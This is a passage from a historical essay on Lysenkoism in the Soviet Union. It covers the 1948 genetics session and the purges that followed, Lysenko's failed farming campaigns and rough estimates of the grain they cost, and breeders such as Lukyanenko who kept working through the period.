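He went on arguing about heredity for a long time, although after that announcement nobody could safely answer him. His main exhibit was a set of tomatoes. He had grafted a variety with ordinary cut leaves and yellow fruit onto one with uncut leaves and red fruit, then sown seed from the lower plant's own fruit. Most of the seedlings resembled the lower plant, but six had cut leaves, and several of those had yellow fruit. Since chromosomes do not cross a graft, Lysenko concluded that the sap must carry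 heredity too.

Zhukovsky had suggested that pollen from one variety had reached the other. Lysenko replied that yellow fruit ruled this out, because such a cross gives red fruit in the first generation. His reply relied on dominance, a regularity that Mendel had described. But he missed a simpler explanation. A plant with cut leaves and yellow fruit looks just like the variety he had grafted on top, so a few seeds of that variety in the wrong packet would produce it. Stray pollen would explain any cut-leaved plants with red fruit. To rule out both mixed seed and stray pollen, he needed to cover the flowers, keep the two lots of seed apart and grow seedlings from ungrafted plants beside the others. In his account of the tomatoes he mentioned none of these precautions, nor the number of seedlings. He also showed a plant with red and yellow fruit in one cluster, which is harder to explain as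 mixed seed and would have been a good reason to repeat the experiment with proper controls.

Some of Lysenko's criticisms were fair. Geneticists had doubled the number of chromosomes in kok-saghyz, a rubber-producing dandelion. He pointed out that in three years of state variety trials the new form had done no better than the ordinary one, and that Zhebrak himself admitted his wheats with extra chromosomes yielded poorly. Such results were a reasonable way to judge a breeder's claims, but Lysenko had refused to accept Konstantinov's trials as a test of vernalization.

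He wrongly claimed that American farmers had no use for genetics. Hybrid maize, which Vavilov had cited in the 1939 debate, was the obvious counterexample.

### Recantations and Rapoport's refusal

The philosopher Zinovy Beletsky (1948) told the session that events in biology were much like those in philosophy the year before. His own letter to Stalin had started the earlier affair, as Kojevnikov reports. In June 1947 the Central Committee had summoned philosophers to criticise a textbook by Georgi Aleksandrov, the head of its propaganda department. Nobody told them what Stalin disliked about the book, so the nearly 50 who spoke had to guess. Aleksandrov then thanked his critics and listed his errors, since custom did not allow him to defend himself. He was demoted but remained in charge of the people who had criticised him.

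The geneticists could defend their views until the last morning of the session. After Lysenko's announcement, three of the eight recanted at once, and four more did so later. In a letter to *Pravda*, Zhebrak explained that he had argued for his views while the Party recognised both schools. He wrote that, as a Party member, he could not go on holding views that its Central Committee had found mistaken, and he did not claim that any experiment had changed his mind.

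Recanting protected them less than it had protected Aleksandrov. Zhebrak and Schmalhausen lost their posts, and Nemchinov lost his directorship.

After the announcement, Rapoport alone refused to admit any mistakes. The Party expelled him, which Borinskaya and colleagues say people considered worse than dismissal, and he could not return to science for about ten years. His refusal did not change the outcome for genetics.

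Lysenko's followers described the session differently to readers abroad. In *The Fundamental Principles of Michurin Genetics*, Glushchenko writes that the academy "unanimously recognised" Michurin's teaching after years of debate. He contrasts the session with the international genetics congress in Stockholm that July, where he says geneticists discussed wiggling ears and long second toes. He chose these titles from more than a hundred papers. By his own account, the organisers had also decided to exclude papers on plant and animal breeding, so the lack of farming topics is weak evidence of what genetics could do for farmers.

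### The orders of August 1948

The Central Committee's secretariat began replacing people on 9 August, two days after the session closed. Vsevolod Stoletov, who also helped edit the verbatim record of the session, took Nemchinov's place at the Timiryazev Academy. Isaak Prezent, Lysenko's chief ideologist, replaced Yudintsev as dean of biology at Moscow University. Schmalhausen lost his position there as head of the department of Darwinism. By the end of the month the state had printed 200,000 copies of the record.

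On 23 August the higher education minister, Sergei Kaftanov, ordered universities and colleges to dismiss everyone who had actively fought the Michurinists and failed to teach students in their spirit. He also told the heads of these institutions to root out Mendelist biology and reorganise teaching and research around Michurin's doctrine. The authorities withdrew and destroyed several textbooks, including Schmalhausen's on Darwinism. TIME's *Dear Teacher* reported that the authorities had ordered new versions of every biology textbook.

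The Academy of Sciences had not organised the session, but its governing Presidium met on 24–26 August to fall into line. The preamble to its resolution, translated as the USSR Academy of Sciences' *Party Control of Science* (1948), called genetics reactionary and "anti-national" and admitted that the Academy had supported it. The resolution's twelve orders appear in the USSR Academy of Sciences' *Michurinist Biology* (1948). Leon Orbeli, a physiologist who refused to repent, lost the leadership of the biology division to Aleksandr Oparin, a supporter of Lysenko known for his theory of the origin of life. The Presidium closed Nikolai Dubinin's laboratory and two others. It also ordered changes in almost everything a critic would need in order to work:

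| What the Presidium ordered | What geneticists lost |
|---|---|
| New members for the institutes' scientific councils | Influence over research and degrees |
| New editorial boards for biological journals | Places to publish results and criticism |
| Revised research plans for 1948–50 | Time and money for experiments |
| Revised publishing plans within a month | Books |
| Revised plans for postgraduate training | Students |

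The Academy's president, Sergei Vavilov, endorsed all this in public, and the Academy lost fewer staff than the universities did.

Laboratories also destroyed their stocks of mutant flies, which geneticists had spent years finding and crossing. Unlike seed, which can be stored for years, a fly line dies unless someone moves the flies to fresh food every few weeks. To replace the stocks, geneticists would have had to ask colleagues in the West, and such contacts had already got Zhebrak into trouble.

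Konstantinov and Zhebrak both lost their posts at the Timiryazev Academy. Lysenko, who had promoted vernalization, became head of its department of genetics and breeding, so students there would now have to ask him whether vernalization worked.

The orders stopped almost all genetic research in the Soviet Union until the mid-1960s, although genetics laboratories began to reopen inside physics institutes in 1956–57. *Triumph of T. D. Lysenko*, part of the online archive Seventeen Moments in Soviet History, states that all genetic research stopped during this period.

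### How many people lost their posts

Vladimir Strunnikov, who headed an Academy commission on the history of Soviet genetics, wrote that the authorities dismissed 127 teachers, 66 of them professors, in the autumn of 1948 alone. He also wrote that several thousand people were dismissed, demoted or removed from leadership after the session. Borinskaya and colleagues cite both figures. Popular accounts often say instead that the state dismissed or imprisoned more than 3,000 biologists.

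These figures count different things. Strunnikov's 127 covers one occupation, one season and one kind of punishment. It may be too low even for that, since more than 50 people lost their positions in the Siberian town of Tomsk, and Moscow University dismissed dozens. His larger figure includes demotions and has no end date. It must also include many people who were not geneticists, because the national conference of 1947 had only about 80 speakers. The figure of 3,000 could be a version of Strunnikov's "several thousands", but it usually refers to the whole campaign against Lysenko's opponents, including the arrests of the 1930s. It is a poor guide to 1948, when most of the known victims lost their jobs but were not imprisoned.

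Sabinin and Aleksandr Promptov, who studied animal behaviour, killed themselves. So did Konstantin Murashinsky, an Omsk specialist in fungi, after he refused to accept the session's results and was accused of fascism. Sergei Chetverikov, a founder of Soviet population genetics, resigned from the university in Gorky. He said that he could not give up genetics and that no geneticist would believe him if he claimed he had. The zoologist Yuri Polyansky, who lost his post at Leningrad University, recalled in 1987 that people had feared incriminating friends under torture more than they had feared for themselves.

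### Why the new appointments lasted

Even after a government lifts a ban on genetics, training new geneticists takes years. A biology student of that time spent about five years on a first degree and three more as a postgraduate, so someone who entered university in the autumn of 1948 could become a lecturer in 1956 without ever having taken a course in genetics.

Suppose a department has twelve members, all appointed for their loyalty to Lysenko. One leaves each year, and the others choose a successor from among their own students. After twelve years the whole staff has changed, but none of them knows any genetics. If the government then insists on a geneticist for every vacancy, it will take seven more years for geneticists to become the majority. It may take longer, because this department and others like it have stopped training geneticists, so seven may be hard to find.

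Dismissing people, as the government had in 1948, could restore genetics faster. But in 1948 Lysenko's followers had been ready to take over. This time the government would have to find people who had kept up with a science they were forbidden to practise. That was harder because degree candidates needed the approval of scientists who had built their careers on Lysenko's doctrine.

Lysenko's position thus came to depend less on the leaders' current opinion of him. *From Partiinost' to Nauchnost' and Not Quite Back Again* (Pollock 2009) describes harsh criticism of Lysenko inside the Central Committee in Stalin's last years. Prezent lost his posts at Moscow University, but Lysenko stayed in power.

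### Copies in other sciences

Scientists in other fields held dozens of similar meetings between 1947 and 1952, and Kojevnikov stresses how much they varied. Many arose from personal feuds or rivalry between institutions. In chemistry, the Academy's leaders ran the discussion themselves and kept their posts. A discussion of how the planets formed stayed largely academic. Physicists prepared for a major meeting that never took place.

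Physiology had its session in 1950. According to Kojevnikov, Soviet physiologists had no serious disagreement about theory, but pupils of Ivan Pavlov, known for his work on conditioned reflexes in dogs, were competing to be recognised as his most faithful successor and to run the institutes he had founded. Pavlov had died in 1936 and Michurin in 1935, so neither could dispute claims made in his name. deJong-Lambert, in *The Uses of the Dead in the Science of Life*, applies to Lysenkoism an anthropologist's work on how East European politicians have used the dead to influence current events.

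Cell biology and microbiology suffered more directly, because the authorities promoted false claims in both fields. Biologists had long known that new cells arise when existing cells divide, but Olga Lepeshinskaia said she had seen cells form out of "living matter" that contained none. Gevork Bosh'ian claimed that viruses and bacteria turn into each other, and that bacteria even turn into antibiotics, which are chemical substances, not organisms. The Academy of Sciences and the Academy of Medical Sciences celebrated both of them at meetings in 1950.

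A few overlooked cells in Lepeshinskaia's material, or a few bacteria in Bosh'ian's virus samples, would have produced what they reported. A competent referee would have asked before publication how they had ruled this out. But the Academy had been removing geneticists from its journals' editorial boards since August 1948, and the referees who remained had seen what happened to people who raised such questions about Lysenko's experiments.

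## Farm policies left uncorrected and what they cost

Vernalization was the first of many farming methods that Lysenko promoted. Some contained a sensible idea, and others made sense only if his theory of heredity was right. Several went from a small demonstration to a government campaign within a year or two, so their first large trials took place on ordinary farms, usually without untreated fields for comparison.

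### Summer planting of potatoes

Potatoes "degenerated" in the hot south of Ukraine. A farmer who bought good seed tubers got a decent crop the first year, a smaller one the second, and little worth harvesting after a few seasons. Lysenko blamed the heat, saying that tubers formed in hot soil aged early and passed their weakness on to the next crop. His remedy, which the Encyclopedia of Ukraine dates to 1935, was to plant in summer instead of spring, so that the tubers formed in the cool of autumn. He claimed this would also improve the potato's heredity.

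By then, plant pathologists abroad had traced most potato degeneration to viruses. A tuber is a piece of its parent plant, so a virus in the parent passes into its tubers, and aphids carry it from sick plants to healthy ones. If a tenth of the seed tubers are infected and aphids infect a third of the remaining healthy plants each summer, the healthy share falls from 90 per cent to 60, then 40, then 27. Aphids breed faster in warm weather, so the virus theory, like Lysenko's, predicted that southern potatoes would do worst.

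An experimenter could have tested whether heat or viruses caused the decline by growing some healthy tubers in hot soil under a mesh too fine for aphids, and others in a cool place among infected plants. The potatoes under the mesh would degenerate if heat was the cause, and those among the infected plants would degenerate if viruses were.

Summer planting had some value. Seed tubers from a late harvest are younger at planting and often sprout more vigorously, and southern growers still use the method to raise seed potatoes. But it cannot cure an infected plant, and it required farms to keep their seed sound until midsummer and then plant it in dry ground. Other countries raised seed potatoes in cool, windy districts with few aphids, pulled out sick plants and inspected the crop before selling it.

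The campaign mainly concerned the southern steppe, which grew a small part of the country's potatoes, so the direct loss was probably modest. The argument lasted much longer than an experiment to settle it would have. In his *Scientific American* article *The Lysenko Affair*, Joravsky (1962) described the dispute over curing potato viruses as still troubling Soviet science, 27 years after the campaign began.

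### Winter wheat on Siberian stubble

In 1939 the government gave Lysenko's academy three to five years to produce a winter wheat for Siberia. Lysenko did not breed one. Instead, while working in Omsk, in western Siberia, during the war, he proposed that farms leave the stubble of the last crop standing and sow winter wheat into the unploughed ground.

Lysenko argued that wheat dies in winter less from cold than from freezing soil that heaves and tears the roots. Firm, unploughed soil moves less, and stubble traps snow, which insulates the plants. Much of this was right. Farmers in Saskatchewan took up a similar method several decades later, but they had hardier varieties, seed drills that could cut through straw, and herbicides to kill the weeds that a plough would have buried.

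Memorial University lists scattering seed on stubble fields among Lysenko's methods. Seed left on the surface germinates unevenly even in good weather, and many Siberian fields sown this way in the 1940s came up thin and weedy. Spring wheat remained Siberia's main wheat, yet Lysenko defended the method for years. Good figures for the area sown and the yields are scarce, so the grain loss cannot be stated precisely.

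Plant breeders eventually made more progress. Kozlov (2013) describes how V. M. Chekurov's laboratory in Novosibirsk obtained a wide range of new wheats while studying winter hardiness. The laboratory belonged to a genetics institute that opened only in 1957, 18 years after the government set its deadline.

Frost continued to cause heavy losses even where farmers had long grown winter crops. Garus reports in *Перезимовка озимых хлебов и увеличение производства зерна*, an article on how winter grain survives the cold, that frost killed 16.4 per cent of the country's winter sowings in 1963–65 and reduced the harvest by about 15 million tonnes of grain a year.

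### Oaks in clusters

In October 1948, two months after the ban on genetics, the government announced a plan to plant more than five million hectares of trees in belts across the southern steppe by 1965. The trees were to shelter fields from hot, dry winds, and new ponds would provide irrigation.

Lysenko instructed workers to sow acorns in clusters, with five holes to a cluster and six or seven acorns in each hole. The year before, he had denied that members of the same species compete, so he expected the seedlings to help each other smother the weeds. He said that as the seedlings grew, the surplus ones would die for the benefit of the rest. He also had farms sow grain between the clusters to protect the young oaks.

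Foresters knew that neighbouring oaks compete for light and water. On the dry steppe, 30 seedlings in a cluster could leave each other short of water, and the grain around them took more. Inspectors found heavy losses in the early 1950s. A trial with a few hundred hectares of clusters beside normally spaced trees, all weeded the same way, could have revealed the problem in three or four years. Instead, the government used cluster planting at full scale from the start. It abandoned the whole plan after Stalin died in 1953.

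EBSCO's *Soviet Plan for the Transformation of Nature* attributes the shelterbelt failure mainly to Lysenko's unverified methods. Andreenkov (2019), in *The Agricultural Technology Development in 1945-1965 in Siberia*, describes shortages and neglect on Siberian farms, which planted shelterbelts even though the decree applied to European Russia and Ukraine. Their nurseries could not supply enough saplings. Nobody looked after even the older belts, so people cut down some of the trees and fires destroyed others. Sowing acorns directly must have looked attractive where saplings were scarce. Lysenko's cluster method probably did the most harm on the European steppe, but with so little care many trees would have died however they were planted.

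### Branching wheat

An ordinary head of wheat is a single spike, but in branching wheat the spike grows side branches, and one head can hold well over a hundred grains, several times the usual number. Borinskaya and colleagues write that Lysenko knew earlier attempts to make branching wheat a farm crop had failed. He still accepted 200 grams of seed from Stalin in late 1946 and promised to solve the problem in two or three years by "retraining" the plant.

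| | Wheat yield (kg per hectare) |
|---|---|
| Usual Soviet yield at the time | 700–800 |
| Yield in exceptionally good conditions | 2,000 |
| Lysenko's promise for branching wheat | 15,000 |

Lysenko promised about twenty times the usual yield. A simple calculation can produce such a figure: multiply the grain in one fine head from a garden plot by the number of heads in a good field. If a head holds 150 grains of 40 milligrams each, it carries 6 grams of grain. A good field has about 250 heads per square metre, which would give 1.5 kilograms per square metre, or 15,000 kilograms per hectare. Lysenko may have arrived at his number differently.

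Branching wheat grows large heads only when each plant has plenty of room, so it is a mistake to expect heads that large at the density of a field. If a farmer sows it as thickly as ordinary wheat, the plants compete for light, water and nitrogen, and the heads shrink and mostly stop branching. Lysenko should have expected this, but he denied that plants of the same species compete.

Most Soviet farms also got too little rain to reach the promised yield. Agronomists now estimate that wheat produces at most about 20 kilograms of grain per hectare for each millimetre of water it uses. A yield of 15,000 kilograms per hectare would therefore need 750 millimetres, while Odessa gets about 450 a year. A grower in New Zealand did harvest just over 17,000 kilograms per hectare in 2020, but in a mild climate and with a modern variety.

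The first harvest, in 1947, was mostly poor, and branching wheat never became a significant farm crop. The country therefore lost little grain because of it, although it helped Lysenko keep Stalin's interest. In 1952 the city of Stavropol put up a sculpture of the two men in which Stalin held a head of branching wheat. The sculpture stood until 1961.

### Hybrid maize

A maize breeder who wants hybrid seed first fertilises plants with their own pollen for six or seven generations. These inbred lines are uniform but small and weak, because inbreeding pairs up harmful versions of genes whose effects are usually hidden. When the breeder crosses two unrelated lines, each supplies working versions of genes that are defective in the other. The offspring are vigorous and very alike. The inbred plants produce little seed, so American breeders of the time crossed two such hybrids to get enough to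 sell.

Lysenko rejected inbred lines because he thought self-pollination damaged a plant's heredity, and he preferred to cross ordinary varieties. But the American method of crossing inbred lines produced higher yields than crosses between varieties, even though the inbred parent plants look weak.

Vavilov's figures for hybrid maize in the 1939 debate, two and a half million tons from 15 million acres, work out to a gain of about 4 centners per hectare. By 1950 hybrids covered roughly three quarters of American maize land. The average American yield rose from about 15 centners per hectare in the 1930s to 34 in 1960, though fertiliser accounts for part of the rise.

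Some Soviet breeders continued to work on inbred lines, but the government adopted them on a large scale only in the mid-1950s, some 16 years after Vavilov argued for them. Khrushchev, Lysenko's patron, wanted much more maize for animal feed, and his government bought hybrid seed from Roswell Garst, an Iowa farmer. This time Khrushchev set Lysenko's objection aside. Lysenko nevertheless led another maize campaign in 1956, according to the *Encyclopedia of Ukraine*.

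Even with better seed, maize was unsuited to some climates. Rychkov (2025) argues in *The use of foreign scientific and production experience in agriculture* that Soviet officials copied foreign methods without regard to local conditions, which reduced output and worsened food supplies. Siberian farms planted maize on hundreds of thousands of hectares of their best land, as Andreenkov reports, although the summer in much of Siberia is too short for the grain to ripen.

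### Estimating the loss in grain

Soviet agriculture had few people whose job was to measure such losses. Aleksandr Lyubishchev, an entomologist who worked on crop pests in Central Asia, described the problem in a 1949 letter (Lyubishchev 1999, *Этика ученого*). His superiors wanted him to put results into practice immediately. They treated the size of the damage, and whether a treatment paid for itself, as secondary, and they distrusted his use of statistics.

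Rough arithmetic can suggest the scale of the losses. If vernalization lowered yields by 5 per cent, which is worse than Konstantinov's trials found, on all 14 million hectares that farms reported in 1940, the loss at 7.5 centners per hectare was about half a million tonnes. If hybrid maize would have added 20 per cent to a yield of 12.5 centners per hectare on 4 million hectares, roughly the area Soviet farms grew for grain before Khrushchev's campaign, the loss was about a million tonnes a year. The table compares these guesses with two losses that had little to do with Lysenko.

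| Cause | Approximate loss of grain (million tonnes a year) |
|---|---|
| Vernalization in 1940, if it cut yields by 5 per cent | 0.5 |
| Lack of hybrid maize around 1950, if hybrids added 20 per cent | 1 |
| Frost damage to winter grain, 1963–65 | 15 |
| Fall in the total harvest from 1962 to 1963 | 33 |

The Soviet Union harvested about 96 million tonnes of grain in 1940 and 81 million in 1950, so the two guesses come to about half of one per cent and a little over one per cent of the harvest. They leave out the wasted farm labour, the potatoes and the trees, and the better varieties that dismissed geneticists might have bred, which could easily have been worth more than everything else on the list.

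Farms also ignored many orders, which reduced the harm. In June 1945 the government told collective farms to rotate their grain with sown grasses, a system that the *Encyclopedia of Ukraine* includes among Lysenko's campaigns. Andreenkov found that by July 1953 only 3.7 per cent of collective farms in the Russian republic had fully adopted the rotations. Many lacked grass seed, and officials kept changing the plans. If farms followed Lysenko's other instructions as loosely, estimates based on official area figures overstate the damage.

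### Soviet and Canadian yields

The Canadian prairies are a better comparison than Western Europe for judging Lysenko's effect, because they are cold and dry like much of the Soviet grain belt. Western Europe harvested two or three times as much wheat per hectare as the Soviet Union in the early 1960s, but it also had milder winters and much more rain.

In 1961–65, wheat yields averaged just under 10 centners per hectare in the Soviet Union and about 14 in Canada, according to figures collected by the United Nations' Food and Agriculture Organization. But Canada's prairie farmers left a third or more of their cropland unsown each year to store moisture and control weeds, which raised yields on the sown fields. If a third of the land lies fallow, 14 centners per sown hectare is about 9 per hectare of cropland. Khrushchev pushed Soviet farms to leave less land fallow. In western Siberia, according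 to Andreenkov, fallow fell from 17.3 per cent of the ploughland in 1953 to 0.8 per cent in 1962.

Earlier comparisons don't support a simple story either. Canadian wheat averaged only about 9 centners per hectare in the 1930s because of severe drought, while official figures put Soviet grain at about 7 in 1933–37. Soviet statisticians also changed what they measured. From 1933 until Stalin's death, they estimated the crop standing in the field, which included grain later lost during harvesting and transport. After his death, they revised the older figures downwards.

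The gap in potato yields was wider. In the early 1960s the Soviet Union averaged about 95 centners per hectare, while Poland, with a climate close to Belarus's, got more than 150. Summer planting explains little of this gap, because most Soviet potatoes grew far from the southern steppe, and families grew a large share on their own small plots.

### Collectivisation, investment and weather

Collectivisation damaged farming before Lysenko had much influence. The slaughter of livestock deprived farms of manure and pulling power, and officials replaced experienced farmers' judgement with sowing orders. Ilyinykh, a historian of Siberian farming, writes that the campaign neglected basic agronomy and let soil fertility fall. In 1932–33 officials pushed vernalization in Siberia along with other untested measures, such as extremely early sowing, so comparing those fields with their neighbours would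 not isolate Lysenko's contribution. Merl, in *Why did the attempt under Stalin to increase agricultural productivity*, looks more broadly at what prevented farms from using better technology between 1929 and 1941.

The state also gave farms too few supplies. Mineral fertiliser was too scarce and expensive for most collective farms in the 1930s and 1940s, and the government paid for a full programme of improvement only from the mid-1960s. Average grain yields then rose from about 10 centners per hectare in 1961–65 to nearly 14 in 1966–70. Lysenko lost his power in the same period, but the improvement can't be credited to his removal alone, because farms were also getting more fertiliser and machinery, the weather was better, and new wheat varieties were spreading.

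Weather could halve a region's crop. Grain in Novosibirsk province yielded only 3.5 centners per hectare in the drought of 1951 and 3.9 in the drought of 1952. Another drought in 1963 cut the yield to 3.5 centners per hectare across Siberia's main grain districts.

Khrushchev's campaign to plough the eastern steppe makes national average yields harder to interpret. By 1960 farms had ploughed almost 42 million hectares. If a country has 100 million hectares that yield 9 centners per hectare and adds 40 million dry hectares that yield 6, its average falls to about 8.1, even though no existing field yields less than before.

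Other safeguards had also failed in Siberia. Scientists repeatedly warned that the new land would erode and asked for fallow, trees and proper rotations. Khrushchev refused the extra fallow, and the government approved tree-planting and soil programmes in 1959 and 1960 but did not fund them. In 1953–54 the government had also closed most of the bodies that controlled seed production. Between 1953 and 1956 the share of Siberian grain land sown with named varieties fell from 80 to 57 per cent. Andreenkov explains the region's falling harvests without mentioning Lysenko.

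### The famines of 1932–33 and 1946–47

The Soviet famine of 1932–33 largely came before Lysenko's rise, although popular accounts often hold him responsible for millions of famine deaths. *The Disastrous Effects of Lysenkoism on Soviet Agriculture*, an encyclopedia article, reports that the leadership turned to Lysenko out of desperation after that famine. Accounts that call him the deadliest scientist in history usually also count the dead of China's Great Leap Forward.

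The 1931 order to use vernalization came before the worst of the famine, but farms treated little land at first, probably tens of thousands of hectares in 1932. The *Encyclopedia of Ukraine* mentions reports of many millions of hectares in the early 1930s, which is hard to reconcile with the 2.1 million that Huxley gives for 1935. Even if farms had vernalized 2.1 million hectares in 1932 and lost the entire crop, that would have been about 2 per cent of the 100 million hectares they sowed with grain.

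Historians disagree about the causes and death toll of the famine of the early 1930s, but none of the explanations below depends on Lysenko's methods. R. W. Davies and Stephen Wheatcroft, in *The Years of Hunger* (2004), estimate 5.5 to 6.5 million deaths. They blame the speed of collectivisation and industrialisation, the state's grain collections and two bad harvests, and do not think Stalin set out to starve people. Mark Tauger, who has studied the 1932 harvest in detail, gives more weight to natural causes. He argues that rust, other crop diseases and bad weather made the harvest much smaller than officials claimed, leaving a real shortage of food. Robert Conquest and many Ukrainian historians hold that Stalin used hunger deliberately against Ukraine, and some demographers put the total number of deaths above eight million.

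The case against Lysenko is somewhat stronger for the famine of 1946–47, because he had run VASKhNIL since 1938. Borinskaya and colleagues put the deaths at about two million, while the economist Michael Ellman estimates 1 to 1.5 million. The war had killed or removed much of the rural workforce and destroyed horses and tractors, and in 1946 drought struck Ukraine, Moldova and central Russia. That year's harvest was about 40 million tonnes, well under half that of 1940.

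A loss of one per cent matters in such a year. At about 200 kilograms of grain per person, half a million tonnes would feed two and a half million people. Lysenko may therefore have made the shortage slightly worse, but the extra grain would have helped only if it had reached the hungry. The government controlled distribution, and it was collecting grain from famine districts while it kept reserves and went on exporting. Ellman argues that those stocks could have prevented much of the famine.

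### Serebrovsky's proposal for insect control

Some of the Soviet Union's losses never appeared in its harvest figures. In 1940 the geneticist Aleksandr Serebrovsky published a way to control insect pests by releasing insects with translocations, in which two different chromosomes have exchanged pieces. An insect with two sets of the rearranged chromosomes still has all its genes and breeds normally with others like it. When it mates with a wild insect, the offspring are also healthy, but many of their eggs or sperm get too much of one piece and none of another.

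In the simplest case, a hybrid makes four kinds of egg or sperm in equal numbers, two of which carry a full set of genes. If someone releases as many translocation insects as there are wild ones, and they all mate at random, a quarter of the next generation will be wild, a quarter will have the translocation and half will be hybrids. Three quarters of all their eggs and sperm are complete, so both parents contribute a complete set in 3/4 × 3/4 = 9/16 of the offspring. In another 1/32, the errors from the two parents cancel out. The remaining 13/32, or about 41 per cent, die.

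Repeated releases would keep the population down without insecticide. But many insects lay hundreds of eggs and most of their larvae die anyway, so losing 41 per cent early on may just leave more food for the rest. Serebrovsky's idea needed field trials with a suitable pest.

Serebrovsky's proposal did not get trials. According to *Lysenko and the Screwworm Fly*, opponents called him an enemy of the people and his genetics pseudoscience. The German invasion of 1941 would have interrupted any trials, but after the war the ban on genetics kept Soviet scientists from returning to the idea. Serebrovsky died in 1948, and his proposal remained little known until 1965.

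In the United States, Edward Knipling developed a related method against the screwworm, a fly whose maggots eat the flesh of living cattle. Workers reared, sterilised and released huge numbers of flies, so that wild females mated without producing young. By the end of the twentieth century they had cleared the fly from North America and most of Central America, although it has since spread back into Mexico. Knipling's campaign used sterile males rather than translocations, so its success does not prove that Serebrovsky's version would have worked.

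## Where genetics and sound breeding survived

After Vavilov's arrest, Johann Eichfeld dismissed most of Vavilov's followers from VIR, but the seed collection kept growing. Between 1946 and 1965 the institute's staff made 130 expeditions and brought back about 200,000 samples. Petr Zhukovsky, who became director in 1951, was one of the eight who had defended genetics at the 1948 session, though he then recanted. Breeders had used the collection since the 1920s, and one of them bred a wheat from it that became famous well beyond the Soviet Union.

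### Bezostaia-1

Pavel Lukyanenko came from a Cossack family in the Kuban, the grain region north of the Caucasus, and joined the Krasnodar breeding station in 1930. Borinskaya and colleagues call him a student of Vavilov's, though he took his degree in Krasnodar and seems to have met Vavilov only a few times. Rust was his main concern. He estimated that brown rust destroyed at least a quarter of the Kuban's winter wheat in 1932, and nearly all of his 49 hybrids failed wholly or partly. He needed parent varieties with better resistance, and most of those he used came from Vavilov's collection.

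His wife and colleague, Polina Aleksandrovna, made the decisive cross in 1935, between an American wheat and an Argentine one.

| Wheat | Where it came from |
|---|---|
| Akakomughi | A short-strawed Japanese wheat |
| Ardito | Bred from Akakomughi by Nazareno Strampelli in Italy, 1920 |
| Klein-33 | Bred in Argentina from Ardito and rust-resistant Spanish wheats |
| Kanred-Fulcaster | The American wheat that Polina Aleksandrovna crossed with Klein-33 |
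| Bezostaia-4 | The result at Krasnodar in 1953: 110 cm tall, resistant to rust and cold |
| Bezostaia-1 | Bred from Bezostaia-4, with shorter straw and a higher yield |

Short straw matters because a heavy head on a long stalk falls over in wind and rain, and the harvester then misses much of the grain. Fertiliser worsens the problem by making the head heavier and the stalk longer. A farmer with a short, stiff wheat can apply more fertiliser and still harvest the crop. Norman Borlaug's team in Mexico used the same trait, also from Japanese wheats, in the varieties behind the Green Revolution, the steep rise in harvests in poorer countries from the 1960s.

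Farms that grew Bezostaia-1 harvested up to 60 centners per hectare, about twice their earlier yields. By the late 1960s the variety covered at least 13 million hectares in the USSR, Eastern Europe, Turkey and Iran, and reportedly 18 million by 1972. It had the highest yield in the international winter wheat trials that began in 1969.

If Bezostaia-1 yielded only 5 centners per hectare more than the wheats it replaced, 13 million hectares of it produced an extra 6.5 million tonnes of grain a year. That is about four times the combined rough estimates of losses from vernalization and the lack of hybrid maize. One good breeder could add more grain than Lysenko's worst campaigns lost, which suggests that the country may have lost a great deal by dismissing others.

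### Articles in Lysenko's journal

Lukyanenko published twice in the journal Lysenko had named after vernalization. His 1941 article, on breeding for rust resistance, cited American research and gave his own results. He mentioned Lysenko only in the last paragraph, where he wrote that he was also using Lysenko's method of crossing varieties by wind pollination.

The 1948 article sounds much more like Lysenko. Lukyanenko promised in its title to change the "nature" of winter and spring wheats by altering the conditions of vernalization. But he reported in the text that most of these experiments had failed or only partly succeeded, and he gave most of the space to tables of rust resistance.

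The historian Mark Tauger reads both articles as camouflage. He is probably right about the second, since a loyal follower would be unlikely to report so many failures. His reading of the first is less certain. He takes Lukyanenko's phrase "maximum selectivity" in fertilisation to mean the opposite of Lysenko's method, but Lysenko himself taught that an egg cell selects the pollen that suits it best, so the phrase may have been a compliment.

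Other biologists did much the same. Krementsov found that they wrote research plans in terms the censors would accept and added short Lysenkoist passages to otherwise normal papers.

Tauger uses Lukyanenko's career to argue against the claim, made in many accounts, that Lysenko set Soviet genetics back by thirty years. Lukyanenko worked at the highest international standard through the worst of the period. Tauger thinks he could do so because he worked in Krasnodar, some 1,200 kilometres from Moscow, and never criticised Lysenko openly. Tauger also cites Joravsky's survey of Soviet biologists and agricultural scientists. Joravsky found that the police arrested a fairly small share of them, and that many of those who lost their jobs found others in the same or a related field.

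Tauger's case is stronger for breeding than for genetics. Wheat fertilises itself, so a breeder who makes a good cross and selects patiently will get a stable variety without knowing any genetics. Lysenko's school did not object to crossing, which Michurin had also practised. Soviet wheat breeding kept up with the rest of the world. Hybrid maize, which depended on the inbred lines that Lysenko rejected, fell far behind.

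Polina Aleksandrovna and her husband also benefited from timing. They had trained in the 1920s, and she made her cross in 1935 with material gathered before Vavilov's arrest. A student who entered a Soviet university in 1948 lacked these advantages.

Distance from Moscow alone also gave little protection. Tomsk is much farther away than Krasnodar, yet the dismissals of 1948 reached it too. Lukyanenko's silence probably helped him more, as did breeding wheat the state badly wanted.

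### Sergei Vavilov at the Academy of Sciences

Sergei Vavilov, Nikolai's younger brother, was a physicist who served as president of the Academy of Sciences from 1945 until his death in 1951. Kojevnikov portrays him as a loyal official who gave the required speeches but sometimes worked quietly against decisions he had promoted in public.

In August 1948 he told the Academy's Presidium that Lysenko's ideas were scientifically correct, and promised to eliminate "reactionary-idealistic biology". In his diary he wrote, "Everything is so sad and shameful." Borinskaya and colleagues argue that his public assent secured permission for the Academy to remove Lysenko's opponents itself, and that the Academy therefore lost fewer people than the universities did.

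The Academy closed Nikolai Dubinin's genetics laboratory, but he stayed on its staff and spent several years studying birds at its forestry institute. The Academy still employed him when it needed a geneticist in the mid-1950s.

It is uncertain how much Vavilov saved. Universities trained the next generation, so the Party would probably have purged them more thoroughly whatever he said. But refusing to cooperate would probably have achieved little, because Stalin could have chosen a more willing president, just as the Academy replaced Leon Orbeli.

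His assent also did harm. He headed the country's leading scientific body, and his brother had died in prison after opposing Lysenko, yet he had now vouched for Lysenko's doctrine. A minister who doubted the doctrine could no longer expect the Academy to confirm those doubts. Kojevnikov describes the choice as between open protest, which would predictably hurt innocent people, and a compromise that looked like the lesser evil.

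### The physics conference of 1949

In the winter of 1948–49 a committee prepared a national physics conference where speakers were expected to condemn quantum mechanics and relativity as "idealist". The authorities cancelled it in March 1949, shortly before it was due to open. The usual explanation is the atomic bomb project. Vizgin (1999), in *The nuclear shield in the 'thirty-year war' of physicists against ignorant criticism*, argues that physicists used their importance to the weapons programme to save physics from the fate of biology.

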